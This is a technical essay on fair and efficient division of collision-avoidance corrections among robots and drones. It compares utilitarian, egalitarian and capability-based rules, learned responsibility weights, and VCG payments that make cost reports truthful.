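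The usual objection to maximin is that it lets any gain to the worst-off, however small, outweigh any loss to someone better off, as long as the loser does not fall below the gainer. Arrow's example is a medical procedure that keeps people barely alive and impoverishes everyone else. In the milder case of the two drones, if costs are proportional to the turn, the utilitarian split costs the delivery company €4 and the photographer nothing. The egalitarian split costs each of them €3.53, so the photographer pays €3.53 to save the company 47 cents. Harsanyi (1975) concluded in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that the principle would lead to absurd decisions.

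Maximin has a more technical flaw, which is repaired by leximin, a refinement that Rawls endorsed. Suppose our three agents are in the western half of a harbour, and in the eastern half there is a boat whose cost nobody can bring below 20. Maximin depends only on the highest cost, so it ranks equally all the western divisions that keep every cost at or below 20. These include the utilitarian split, equal shares, and even divisions in which the agents swerve more than they need to. Leximin breaks the tie by minimising the second-highest cost, then the third-highest, and so on, which would return the western agents to costs of 4.97, 3.51 and 3.51.

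### Penalised for correcting cheaply

Under the utilitarian split with quadratic costs, agent i's cost is μ²/(2a_i), so the agent that minds correction least bears the highest cost. Many people see this as a penalty for being flexible.

Minimising total cost can even discourage improvement. Suppose agent 1 starts with a₁ = 2, like its neighbours, so each agent takes 4 units at a cost of 16. Agent 1's owner then buys better planning software, which lowers a₁ to 1. The total cost drops from 48 to 36 and each neighbour's cost falls from 16 to 9, but agent 1's cost rises from 16 to 18, leaving its owner worse off. Agent 1's cost would have fallen to 12.35 under the egalitarian split and to 8 under equal shares.

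The complaint reflects a broader disagreement that Arrow describes. Both utilitarians and Rawls treat everyone's abilities as a common pool, available for whatever distribution justice requires. Many people hold instead that individuals are entitled to what they produce, and Arrow reports that he struggled to persuade his economics students that this was not self-evident. The egalitarian split does not resolve the disagreement, because agent 1 still makes the largest correction under it. Harsanyi made the same objection to Rawls, whose theory he thought would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone with good health, talent or money.

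The standard reply is that agents can compensate each other. Under the utilitarian split, agents 2 and 3 can each pay 3 to agent 1. Agent 1's cost then falls to 18 − 6 = 12 and the others' costs rise to 9 + 3 = 12, so all three do better than the 12.35 they would each bear under the egalitarian split. Whenever agents can make payments, they can choose the split with the lowest total cost and then decide how evenly to share that cost. The reply works only if the payments are actually made, because agent 1 gains nothing from hypothetical ones. It also requires someone to know the costs, and once payments depend on reported costs, agents have new reasons to misreport them.

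### Comparing one agent's cost with another's

All the arguments so far have compared the agents' losses. Suppose instead that such comparisons are impossible, and each agent can only rank the divisions for itself, preferring a smaller share to a larger one. The agents will then disagree about any two different divisions of exactly 12 units, because reducing one agent's share means increasing someone else's.

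Majority voting does not settle which split is best. Agents 2 and 3 prefer shares of (6, 3, 3) to (4, 4, 4), agents 1 and 2 prefer (5, 2, 5) to (6, 3, 3), and agents 1 and 3 prefer (4, 4, 4) to (5, 2, 5), so each split loses to another. Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions, no method can simultaneously accept any combination of rankings, yield a consistent social ranking, respect unanimity, compare two options using only individuals' rankings of those two, and avoid making anyone a dictator.

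Sen proved that the impossibility remains even when each agent knows how strong its preferences are, for example that 6 units are four times as bad as 3, if each measures them on its own private scale. Removing the impossibility requires some comparison between agents, and different objectives need different comparisons. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparing levels from comparing differences. The utilitarian split needs differences, such as whether one more unit would hurt agent 1 more than agent 2, regardless of who was worse off to begin with. The egalitarian split needs levels. Squaring everyone's cost leaves the egalitarian split unchanged, because it doesn't change who is worst off, but turns the utilitarian objective into the one with p = 2.

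Intermediate objectives also need a meaningful zero. Suppose the planner adds a fixed charge of 10 to every agent's cost. The utilitarian and egalitarian splits do not change, but at p = 2 agent 1's share rises from 5.31 to 5.45. Following the nominal plan is a natural zero for safety corrections, but it is less secure than it seems because operators can misdeclare their plans. If nobody can defend a zero, few rules remain. The encyclopedia cites a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers for the case where levels and differences are comparable but there is no fixed zero. The only rules that then satisfy a short list of conditions, including equal treatment of individuals and a minimal concern for equity, are leximin and those that follow the sum except perhaps in ties.

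Euros have a common unit and a zero, and an operator can bid the amount it would give up to avoid a correction. But bids compare amounts of money, and the hardship behind a euro varies. Suppose that a share of Δ causes every operator the same hardship, ½ · Δ², and that the owners of agents 2 and 3 are richer, so that a euro matters half as much to them. They would pay twice as many euros to avoid the same correction, so a planner would infer a = 2 from their bids. The split with the lowest total cost in euros is again 6, 3 and 3. It causes hardship of 18, 4.5 and 4.5, or 27 in total, whereas equal shares would cause 8 each, or 24. The split that is optimal in euros therefore increases total hardship, and the poorest operator bears all of the increase. A planner who sees only the bids could not distinguish these owners from ones who suffer twice as much from the same correction.

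A multiplier on an agent's valuation thus acts as a weight in the sum, whatever its origin. Corbin and colleagues deliberately use such a multiplier in their experiment. A robot's valuation of credit c is proportional to 1 − e^(−5c) and grows eightfold with each encounter the robot has been through. When a robot with one earlier encounter meets a newcomer, equal marginal values require 10c = 5 + ln 8, which gives the experienced robot c ≈ 0.71, the credit their auction awarded. The objective is still a plain sum, and it favors robots that have already given way only because of the factor of eight, which the experimenters chose.

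Some economists think the profession worries too much about comparing utility between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons on grounds of common sense and practicality, and argues that questions of distribution cannot be answered without them. Harsanyi thought that people could estimate each other's losses by asking how someone with those tastes and circumstances would fare, and that these estimates would often be wrong but still meaningful. A planner could conceivably estimate a delivery flight's loss from its battery charge and deadline, but the photographer's loss would be much harder to estimate.

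### The price of fairness

A planner who accepts the comparison may want to know how much a more even division reduces total utility or raises total cost. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price of fairness as the relative loss in total utility when a fair allocation replaces the one with the highest sum. For burdens, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of fair division*, use the ratio of the total cost of the best fair division to the lowest possible total cost.

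In the three-agent example, the egalitarian split has a price of 37.06/36 ≈ 1.03. The total cost is about 3% above the minimum, and the highest individual cost falls by 31%, from 18 to 12.35. The price at p = 2 is 1.013. With equal shares, the total cost is 11% above the minimum, and the highest individual cost is still 16.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) defines the converse measure, the price of efficiency, as the relative loss to the worst-off user compared with the max-min allocation. In cost terms, the utilitarian split leaves its worst-off agent with a cost 46% higher than necessary.

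These percentages depend on the baseline, so a low one means little unless the baseline is known. If the planner measures utility as each agent's saving compared with doing all 12 units alone, total utility is 360 − 36 = 324 under the utilitarian split and 322.94 under the egalitarian split. The price of fairness, now measured as a loss of utility, falls to 0.3%, although no agent's cost has changed.

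The price is low here because the agents are similar. For n agents with quadratic costs, let x_i = 1/√a_i. The ratio of the egalitarian to the utilitarian total is

n · (x₁² + … + x_n²) / (x₁ + … + x_n)².

The ratio of the egalitarian split's total cost to the minimum total is 1 when all agents are alike and approaches n when one agent can correct at far lower cost than the rest. With a = 1, 100 and 100, the egalitarian split costs each agent 50, while the split with the lowest total costs agent 1 69.2 and each neighbour 0.7. The totals are 150 and 70.6, so the ratio is 2.1. Caragiannis and colleagues found the same ceiling for divisible chores with additive costs, scaled so that the whole burden costs each agent 1. Making all costs equal in that setting can multiply the minimum total by as much as n.

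Worst cases of this kind are a poor guide to ordinary traffic because they describe the least favourable mix of agents. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) sharpened the bounds for goods and extended the max-min fairness bound to players whose best attainable utilities differ, but these are still worst-case bounds. How often one drone can make a correction at a hundredth of its neighbours' cost is an empirical question. Fairness requirements can also increase computing time and cause a search to miss solutions. In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, the search for collision-free routes succeeded less often as the limit on envy between agents became stricter.

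## Division rules that ask agents nothing about their costs

The utilitarian and egalitarian splits both depend on a₁, a₂ and a₃, which only the agents know. Most collision-avoidance software does not use these values. As Corbin and colleagues point out, existing methods based on barrier functions usually share the effort equally, fix each agent's contribution in advance or learn it from data. Because these rules do not ask operators for their costs, operators cannot overstate them. But the split each rule produces minimises total cost only if the agents' costs happen to have the right form.

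### Equal halves

If two robots on a collision course each treat the other as an obstacle that will not react, both make the whole correction. *NH-TTC* (2019) describes how their paths then oscillate, because the conflict disappears, both robots turn back towards their goals, and the conflict returns. The usual remedy is reciprocity, in which each robot makes half of the correction and relies on the other for the rest.

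The best-known version is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. According to *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014), the method finds the smallest change in two robots' relative velocity that prevents a collision within a set time, and each robot makes at least half of that change. If the relative velocity has to change by 2 m/s, the robots each change their own velocity by 1 m/s, in opposite directions. Each robot needs to know only its own velocity and the other's relative position and velocity, so the two don't have to negotiate.

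Earlier barrier functions for robot teams also divided responsibility equally. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) allows other fractions, which the designer fixes in advance or neighbouring robots agree on by radio. Under any such division, each robot must meet its own part without help, so it moves more cautiously than under a joint controller. In extreme cases, no control meets all of a robot's parts, and the robots brake to a standstill, which is safe but can leave them deadlocked.

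Equal shares minimise the largest share. They also minimise total cost if all agents have the same cost function and each additional unit costs more than the last. In the three-agent example the agents' costs differ, so shares of 4, 4 and 4 cost 40 instead of 36.

*Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (2022) derives unequal weights from a "personality" for each agent. In a test where two robots swap places, the more egoistic robot gets a weight of 0.8 and a looser speed limit, and the other gets 0.2 and a tighter one. This works as long as a central designer sets the personalities. If operators could choose them, the choice would amount to a cost report, and every operator would choose an egoistic personality to get the looser limit.

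### The least-squares safety filter

A safety filter leaves the nominal controls unchanged when they are safe and otherwise replaces them with the closest safe ones. Wang and colleagues measure closeness by the sum of squared changes over all robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory of small robots that applies this kind of filter to commands from remote users. Corbin and colleagues later used the Robotarium to compare their auction with such a filter.

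Write δ_i = u_i − û_i for agent i's change of control. With a single safety constraint and no limits on the controls, the filter minimises

|δ₁|² + … + |δ_n|²  subject to  A₁δ₁ + … + A_nδ_n ≥ S.

To see how this divides the correction, first fix agent i's share at Δ_i. The smallest change that delivers this share points in the direction of A_i, where a given change has the most effect on safety. It has size Δ_i/|A_i|, so it adds Δ_i²/|A_i|² to the sum. It remains to choose the shares. Moving a little correction from one agent to another lowers the sum until Δ_i/|A_i|² is the same for everyone. Since the shares add up to S,

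Δ_i = S · |A_i|² / (|A₁|² + … + |A_n|²).

An agent with twice the authority contributes four times as much and changes its control twice as much. An agent with no authority, such as a boat pointing straight at the other one, gets no share.

If changing its control costs agent i's owner ½·w_i·|δ_i|², as in the two-boat example, then a_i = w_i/|A_i|² and the utilitarian shares are proportional to |A_i|²/w_i. The filter's shares are proportional to |A_i|². The two splits coincide only if w_i is the same for every agent that has any authority, that is, if all owners value a given deviation alike. The filter's result therefore depends on how the coefficients a = 1, 2, 2 arise:

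| Squared authority of agents 1, 2, 3 | w₁, w₂, w₃ | Filter's shares | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 36 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 40 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 4 | 2.4, 4.8, 4.8 | 48.96 |

In the last row, the filter gives the smallest share to the agent for which correction costs least. The total is 36% above the minimum and higher than with equal shares.

Squared changes are also hard to compare between different kinds of vehicle. The two survey boats have equal authority and split the 12 units 6 and 6. But if the software records boat 2's rate of turn in degrees per second instead of radians, a turn that counts as 1 for boat 1 counts as 57² for boat 2, and boat 1 ends up with more than 99.9% of the correction. This mistake is easy to avoid with two identical boats, but there is no natural way to convert between a boat's steering and a drone's acceleration,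 so whoever chooses the scale determines how the correction is split.

### Shares in proportion to capability

A robot that accelerates slowly may be unable to deliver half of a correction. Wang and colleagues therefore assign each robot in a pair a fraction of the correction equal to its own acceleration limit divided by the sum of both limits. If the limits are 3 and 1 m/s² and the pair needs a correction of 12 units, the more agile robot contributes 9 and the other 3. The same fractions apply when the robots still have room to approach each other, so the more agile robot gets most of the freedom to do so.

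Both robots in this example use the same percentage of their capability, so the highest percentage is as low as possible. The split is egalitarian if the percentage of capability used is the right measure of cost, which it isn't for an owner who cares about a missed appointment. An operator could also gain by understating its robot's limit. If a neighbour's limit is 3 m/s², a robot that reports 1 m/s² instead of 3 m/s² cuts its share from a half to a quarter. Wang and colleagues also have robots estimate their neighbours' limits from the neighbours' movements. An operator would then have to fly its robot sluggishly to get the same advantage.

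In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different measure of capability, based on how strongly a robot can accelerate from its current velocity toward its nominal one. The larger this value is relative to the neighbour's, the larger the robot's share of the correction. They then check whether each robot can deliver its share and assign any excess to its neighbour. Suppose two robots have equal values and need 12 units in total, but one can deliver only 5 and the other 10. The initial split of 6 and 6 becomes 5 and 7. If the two together cannot deliver the full correction, the rule returns to equal halves, and a robot that has no safe control brakes as hard as it can.

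The first step oddly gives a larger initial share to a robot that an earlier conflict has slowed down, while a robot already moving at its nominal velocity has no gap to close and so starts with a share of zero. In Corbin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, robots that had already given way placed a higher value on being spared.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with up to 30 robots of five kinds, including car-like vehicles and vehicles that could only drive forwards. With 30 robots and equal halves, a robot had no control that met its assigned shares in 3.48% of cases, counted across all robots and time steps. Capability weighting lowered this to 2.29%, and reassigning the excess lowered it further to 1.92%. The forward-only vehicles benefited most, with their rate falling from 13.47% to 6.62%, while the most manoeuvrable robots saw almost no change. In a trial with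 five real robots, the more manoeuvrable ones made the larger detours, as intended, but this does not show whose detour mattered more.

### One agent for each conflict

If one agent can resolve a conflict alone, the agents may not need to divide the correction. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2025) have the two agents in each conflict bid their estimated effort. Each agent calculates the smallest change to its control that would meet the constraint without help and sends the square of that change to its neighbours as its bid. The lower bidder takes the constraint, up to a limit on how many constraints one agent may hold. An agent whose acceleration limit rules out the manoeuvre bids infinity, and if neither agent can meet the constraint alone, both enforce it temporarily.

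*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) assigns responsibility for conflicts centrally. It uses a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable is 1 if an agent is responsible for a conflict and 0 if it isn't. The programme minimises the sum of the estimated efforts, provided that every conflict has at least one responsible agent. Autenrieb and colleagues assume that an agent's efforts for different conflicts add up and that every agent can carry out whatever it is assigned. The best assignment then gives each conflict to whichever of its two agents has the lower estimate, so it can be found by comparing the two estimates for each conflict.

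Both methods are meant to keep the total of squared control changes low, but they consider only all-or-nothing splits. With quadratic costs, this restriction leads to a much higher total. If one survey boat makes the whole turn, the squared change is 1, while two half turns add up to ½. In the three-agent example, having the lowest-cost agent make the whole correction would cost 72, twice the utilitarian total. All-or-nothing splits make more sense where marginal cost falls, as in the photographer's case.

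In a simulation with 100 agents, all of them reached their goals within 7.50 seconds under the central assignment, compared with 22.60 seconds when both agents in a conflict enforced the constraint. This shows that duplicated effort is wasteful, but not that one responsible agent is better than two that share the work, because the simulation didn't test sharing. The simulation also ignored limits on the controls. Autenrieb and Spiller illustrated the auction with 3, 8 and 20 agents but didn't compare it with another method.

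The word "auction" is misleading, since no agent pays anything. Either survey boat would have to turn at 1 radian per second to resolve the conflict alone, so both should bid 1. If boat 2 bids 2 instead, boat 1 makes the whole turn and boat 2 does not turn at all. The method therefore depends on honest bids, which is a reasonable assumption for the cooperative fleets that both papers are written for, but not for competing delivery companies. When the vehicles are identical and can accelerate equally in every direction, as in these simulations, each agent in a pair would need exactly the same change if it knew the other's true plan. Honest bids then differ only because each agent has to guess what the other will do, so they are a poor guide to which agent is better placed to make the change.

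### Weights learned from human drivers

People routinely settle such conflicts without stating their costs. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, try to recover the rule people follow. They take the least-squares filter and multiply each agent's squared change by a weight γ_i, so that an agent with a higher weight deviates less. They then fit the weights so that the filter's output matches what drivers did. The resulting shares are proportional to |A_i|²/γ_i, apart from small correction terms. This would be the utilitarian split if the weights equalled the owners' true w_i.

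The method's weights describe who gives way, and they need not match the agents' costs, because people give way for many reasons besides low cost. The model learned from recordings of pairs of drivers swapping lanes in a simulator that the slower car yields to the faster one. A planner who adopted this rule would reward speed regardless of the trip's purpose. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung want to capture such norms, so they distinguish their method from VR-ORCA, a variant of reciprocal avoidance that picks the split with the smallest deviations from the agents' preferred velocities.

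The weights also depend on a guess about what each driver wanted to do. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data do not show whether a driver braked because they wanted to or because they had to. If the model overestimates how fast a driver wanted to go, ordinary slow driving looks like a concession.

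Inconsistent behaviour is another problem. When the two cars in the simulator started side by side at equal speed, sometimes one went first and sometimes the other, and the model learned equal weights for every situation. Remy and colleagues therefore predict a probability distribution over weights in their 2026 work with recorded traffic. They tested the new model on artificial data in which the weights were about 0.8 and 0.2 half the time and reversed the other half, and it recovered both patterns.

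It is harder to tell whether the method works on real traffic, because nobody can observe the true weights. Remy and colleagues instead checked how well the weights predicted the paths of cars at one intersection over the next second. Predicting that every car would follow the model's assumed desired motion gave an average error of 0.41 metres. Five versions of the responsibility model reduced this to between 0.18 and 0.22 metres, and a model that predicted the controls directly, without weights, reached 0.14. Of these five versions, the two with the lowest average error had learned to give all cars the same weight in every scene, because most cars were driving at constant speed. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned who yields to whom.

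Cosner and colleagues went further and used a learned rule to drive. The rule adds a learned amount to each car's equal share of the safety requirement, and this amount is positive if the car should do more. In 120 simulated city scenarios of 10 seconds each, safety violations occurred in one scenario (0.83%) with the learned rule and three (2.5%) with the equal split. A rule that assumed the worst of every other driver also had violations in 0.83% of scenarios, but its car covered about 6% less distance and spent more time off the road. The difference between the learned rule and the equal split is too small to rely on, and part of it may come from extra caution rather than a better division. The learned amounts only have to add up to at least zero, and the training favours larger ones, so the cars together may do more than safety requires.

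### The largest margin for the worst-placed agent

Sah and Keshavan's linear programme, which searches for a split that every agent can carry out, handles all conflicts at once. This matters because a vehicle in three conflicts has to meet three shares with the same control. Let b_k be the requirement of constraint k, and let θ_{k,i} be the fraction of it that agent i must meet. The agent's margin on that constraint is its contribution minus its part of the requirement, A_{k,i}·u_i − θ_{k,i}·b_k. The programme chooses all the fractions and controls together so as to maximise t, subject to

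t ≤ A_{k,i}·u_i − θ_{k,i}·b_k  for every constraint k and every agent i in it.

The fractions for each constraint must be non-negative and add up to 1, and each control must stay within its limits. The problem is linear because the positions and speeds determine the requirements b_k. If the best t is zero or more, every agent can carry out its part. A central computer then broadcasts the fractions, and each agent picks the control closest to its nominal plan that meets its shares. If t is negative, no division works, and the agents apply the controls from the programme, which minimise the worst shortfall.

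Suppose that, of the two survey boats, boat 1 can turn at up to 0.4 radians per second and boat 2 at up to 0.8, so they can contribute at most 4.8 and 9.6 units. An equal split fails because boat 1 cannot contribute 6 units. Capability weighting assigns 4 and 8, which leaves margins of 0.8 and 1.6. The linear programme assigns 3.6 and 8.4, which leaves each boat a margin of 1.2.

For each type of fleet, Sah and Keshavan compared the rules on the same 160 random tasks. In each task, 6 to 12 vehicles crossed a square 5.2 metres wide. In the mixed fleets, the strongest vehicle could have up to four times the acceleration of the weakest. They counted a step as infeasible if at least one vehicle had no control that met its shares.

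| Rule, mixed fleets | Infeasible steps, 6 vehicles | Infeasible steps, 12 vehicles | Infeasible steps, all runs | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.9% | 68.4% | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Capability-weighted | 23.9% | 68.0% | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimised margin | 6.3% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

A central filter that controlled all vehicles jointly was infeasible at 5.6% of steps, so the optimised split removes almost all of the disadvantage of letting each vehicle control itself. Fleets of identical vehicles gave nearly the same figures. However, 24 of 160 runs still violated the safety distance. These results all come from simulation, and the linear programme requires the positions and speeds of the whole fleet at every step.

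Capability weighting did far worse in Sah and Keshavan's simulation than in Kim and colleagues' tests, where it cut failures by almost half. The two papers count failures differently. If failures were independent, Kim and colleagues' 3.48% per robot would mean that at least one of 30 robots failed in about two-thirds of all steps, so the starting failure rates are closer than they look. The difference in improvement probably arises because each vehicle in Sah and Keshavan's simulation had a single control, and measuring capability one conflict at a time doesn't account for several conflicts needing that control at once.

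An agent's margin is what it could still do, which is unrelated to what it loses. Boat 2 gets 8.4 of the 12 units because it has the better rudder, even if a correction costs its owner more. Suppose a = 1 for boat 1 and a = 2 for boat 2. The split of 3.6 and 8.4 then costs about 77 in total. The cheapest split the boats can carry out is 4.8 and 7.2, which costs about 63 but puts boat 1 at its limit, with no margin. A planner who worries about gusts and sensor errors might well accept the extra 14 in exchange for the reserve, but equal margins do not make the burden fair. The programme also fixes only the worst margin. Where several divisions achieve it, the software may pick any of them, and the shares that fall to the other vehicles' owners depend on that pick.

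### What the rules lose when costs differ

Apart from the bids in the cooperative auction, these rules leave an operator no cost report to falsify. They are truthful about costs in the same way as a coin toss. The loss from ignoring costs can be small. With quadratic costs, equal shares cost

(average of a_i) × (average of 1/a_i)

times the minimum. For a = 1, 2, 2 this is 1.11. For a = 1, 100 and 100 it is 22.8, because two agents each bear a cost of 800 for a correction that agent 1 could have made almost alone for 72.

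Weighting by authority or capability doesn't remove this risk. Under any rule, at least one of the three agents must take 4 or more of the 12 units. If the rule ignores costs, that agent may be the one with a = 1,000, which would then lose at least 8,000. The egalitarian split would keep the total loss within three times the minimum, but calculating it requires the agents' true coefficients.

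## Overstated costs and the payments that remove the incentive

To avoid losses of that size, the planner has to ask the agents for their coefficients. Suppose it computes the utilitarian split from their reports, and no money changes hands. If agent 1 reports a₁ = 2 instead of 1, its share falls from 6 units to 4, the same as the shares of agents 2 and 3. Its cost falls from 18 to 8, but the costs of agents 2 and 3 each rise from 9 to 16, and the true total rises from 36 to 40.

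Agent 1 can reduce its share further by reporting more than 2. If the others report honestly, a report of r gives it a share of 12/(1 + r), so reporting 5 leaves it with 2 units and reporting 11 leaves it with 1. The others have the same incentive, because a higher report always means a smaller share. If the planner caps reports at 10, all three agents will report 10 and the planner will divide the correction equally, as it would have done without any reports.

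### Charging each agent for the others' costs

Agent 1's lie saves it 10 and costs its neighbours 14. It would lose interest in lying if it had to pay for that harm. VCG payments, which carry the names of the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, work this way. The planner chooses the split with the lowest reported total cost, and agent i pays

p_i = (sum of the other agents' reported costs under this split) − h_i,

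where h_i may be any amount that doesn't depend on agent i's own report. Economists call every payment of this form a Groves payment and usually reserve "VCG" for particular choices of h_i.

The proof that honesty is optimal is short. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, gives a version of it that goes back to Groves and Martin Loeb. Putting the payment into the utility formula gives

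u_i = −(agent i's true cost + the others' reported costs) + h_i.

Agent i cannot influence h_i, so it wants the split that minimises the sum in brackets. The planner minimises the sum of all reported costs. If agent i reports honestly, the two sums are the same, so the planner picks the split that agent i would pick for itself. A false report can only change which split the planner picks, so it cannot leave agent i better off. The argument holds even if the other agents lie.

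In the example, the sum in brackets is 36 if agent 1 is honest and 8 + 32 = 40 if it reports 2. Lying now leaves it 4 worse off, the same amount by which the lie raises the total.

The proof depends on the planner minimising a sum and finding the true minimum. It doesn't apply to the egalitarian split, which doesn't minimise a sum. Chakrabarti and Dixit tested the effect of payments in 70 simulated landings, in which one of three aircraft multiplied its cost parameters by 100. This lie raised the aircraft's utility by about 240,000 on average without payments, in the simulation's cost units, and lowered it by about 2.7 million on average with them. Even with payments, the lie still benefited the aircraft in some runs because the planner only approximated the best plan.

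Honesty remains optimal when a planner counts some agents' costs more heavily, provided it fixes the weights in advance and rescales the payments to match. Honesty may not be optimal if the weights depend on the agents' reports. In *A Two-stage Mechanism for Prioritized Trajectory Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak simulated six vehicles and gave more weight to those with farther to go. One vehicle falsely claimed a more distant destination and cut its total cost, including the VCG payment, from 62.9 to 15.7. An extra charge for manipulating the weights raised the vehicle's total cost under the same lie to 169.9.

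### The reference point decides who pays

The proof leaves h_i almost free, and this choice decides whether agents pay or receive money. One way to set it is to imagine that agent i contributes a fixed reference share, r, and to let h_i be the lowest cost at which the others could supply the remaining 12 − r units. For quadratic costs this is

h_i = (12 − r)² / (2B_i),

where B_i is the sum of 1/a_j over the other agents. For agent 1, B is 1, and for agents 2 and 3 it is 1.5. Under the utilitarian split, the agents other than agent 1 bear 18, and the agents other than agent 2 bear 27.

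| Reference share | Agent 1 pays | Agents 2 and 3 each pay | Planner's balance | Final loss of agents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −54 | −21 | −96 | −36, −12, −12 |
| 12 | 18 | 27 | +72 | 36, 36, 36 |
| 4 | −14 | 5.67 | −2.67 | 4, 14.67, 14.67 |

A negative loss is a profit.

With a reference share of 0, every agent has a right to its nominal plan, and the planner pays each agent the amount its help saves the others. Without agent 1, the other two would have to make 6 units of correction each, at a total cost of 72. With agent 1's help, their cost falls to 18, so agent 1 receives 54. In total, the planner pays the three agents 96 for a correction that costs them 36.

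In *Mechanism Design for Social Law Synthesis under Incomplete Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use this reference to pay agents for accepting restrictions on their actions. They prove that this works only if no agent is indispensable. If agents 2 and 3 could contribute at most 5 units each, they could not close the deficit without agent 1, and the formula would put no limit on what agent 1 receives. They also show that even without such a monopoly, the total paid out can be a large multiple of the net benefit.

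With a reference share of 12, no agent has a claim to relief, and each pays for all the costs the others bear. The planner takes in 72, and every agent ends up 36 worse off, as if it had borne the whole group's cost alone. Chakrabarti and Dixit use a related reference, the airspace without the agent. When two drones conflict, removing either one removes the conflict, so the photographer would pay €4 for the parcel drone's detour. But that money goes to the planner, and the delivery company gets nothing for its detour.

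For auctions of goods, Clarke's choice of h_i resolves this tension. The lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* show that it follows from two requirements, that nobody loses by taking part and that the organiser pays nobody to do so. When agents share a burden, these requirements conflict, because an agent that could otherwise keep to its nominal plan will not accept a costly share without payment.

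A reference share of 4 is a compromise in which each agent answers for an equal part of the correction. Agent 1 does more and receives 14, and the other two do less and pay 5.67 each. All three end up better off than under equal shares, which would cost them 8, 16 and 16. This is no accident of the numbers. Let T be the lowest possible sum of agent i's true cost and the others' reported costs. An honest agent's utility is h_i − T. One split open to the planner gives agent i exactly 4 units and has the others supply the remaining 8 as cheaply as they can, at a total cost of C_i(4) + h_i. Since T is the minimum, T ≤ C_i(4) + h_i, and therefore

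h_i − T ≥ −C_i(4).

So an honest agent never does worse than under equal shares, whatever the others report.

The planner is still 2.67 short, and it can't make up the difference by paying agent 1 less. If agent 1's coefficient had been 2, its best share would have been 4 units, and the rule would have left it exactly as well off as equal shares. Any lower h₁ would then have made it worse off than equal shares. Because h₁ must not depend on agent 1's report, the planner cannot lower it only when a₁ = 1. With quadratic costs, this rule produces a deficit unless all three coefficients are the same, in which case it balances but there is nothing to correct.

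### Why the payments rarely balance

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that when agents may have any cost function, a mechanism that always selects the lowest-cost split can make honesty optimal in every situation only by using Groves payments. Holmström extended the result to much smaller sets of cost functions, provided that any function in the set can be changed smoothly into any other without leaving the set. Quadratic costs with a coefficient anywhere between 1 and 2 meet this condition. Holmström called the result negative because Groves payments need not add up to zero.

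In the three-agent example they cannot. The payments add up to 2T − (h₁ + h₂ + h₃), where T is now the lowest total cost, so balance requires 2T = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ for every combination of coefficients. Take the eight combinations in which each coefficient is either 1 or 2:

| Agents with a = 1 | Number of combinations | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 48 |
| 1 | 3 | 36 |
| 2 | 3 | 28.8 |
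| 3 | 1 | 24 |

Adding the totals for the combinations with an even number of 1s and subtracting the totals for those with an odd number gives 48 − 108 + 86.4 − 24 = 2.4. The same calculation for h₁ gives zero, because h₁ does not depend on a₁ and so each of its values appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same goes for h₂ and h₃. Twice T therefore can't equal their sum in all eight cases.

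Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, turned this kind of check into a general test based on derivatives. With two agents, balance is impossible in any case where each report affects the decision. With three or more, they found one family of preferences that passes, and its counterpart here would be a cost of

θ_i·Δ_i + ½·Δ_i²,

with θ_i private and the curvature known. As long as every agent contributes something, the lowest total cost then contains no term that involves all three private numbers at once. It has only squares and products of two, and the planner can put each product of two into the third agent's h. In the running example the private number is the curvature, and Laffont and Maskin show that balance fails for the corresponding family in their model too. They conjectured that the first family is the only interesting one that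 permits it.

Payments among the agents can remove the incentive to overstate costs if the possible coefficients have gaps between them. Suppose everyone knows that each vehicle belongs to one of two classes, with a coefficient of exactly 1 or 2. Then the following payments work. If only one agent reports 1, it receives 6 from each of the other two. If two agents report 1, each receives 4 from the third. If all reports agree, nobody pays.

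In our example, agent 1 receives 12 and loses 6 overall. If it claimed a coefficient of 2, the agents would split the work equally and it would lose 8. If its coefficient really were 2 and it claimed 1, it would make 6 units at a cost of 36, receive 12 and lose 24, instead of the 16 it would lose by being honest. Honesty is also better in the other four comparisons. The rule is truthful, finds the lowest-cost split, balances payments exactly and never leaves any agent worse off than equal shares would.

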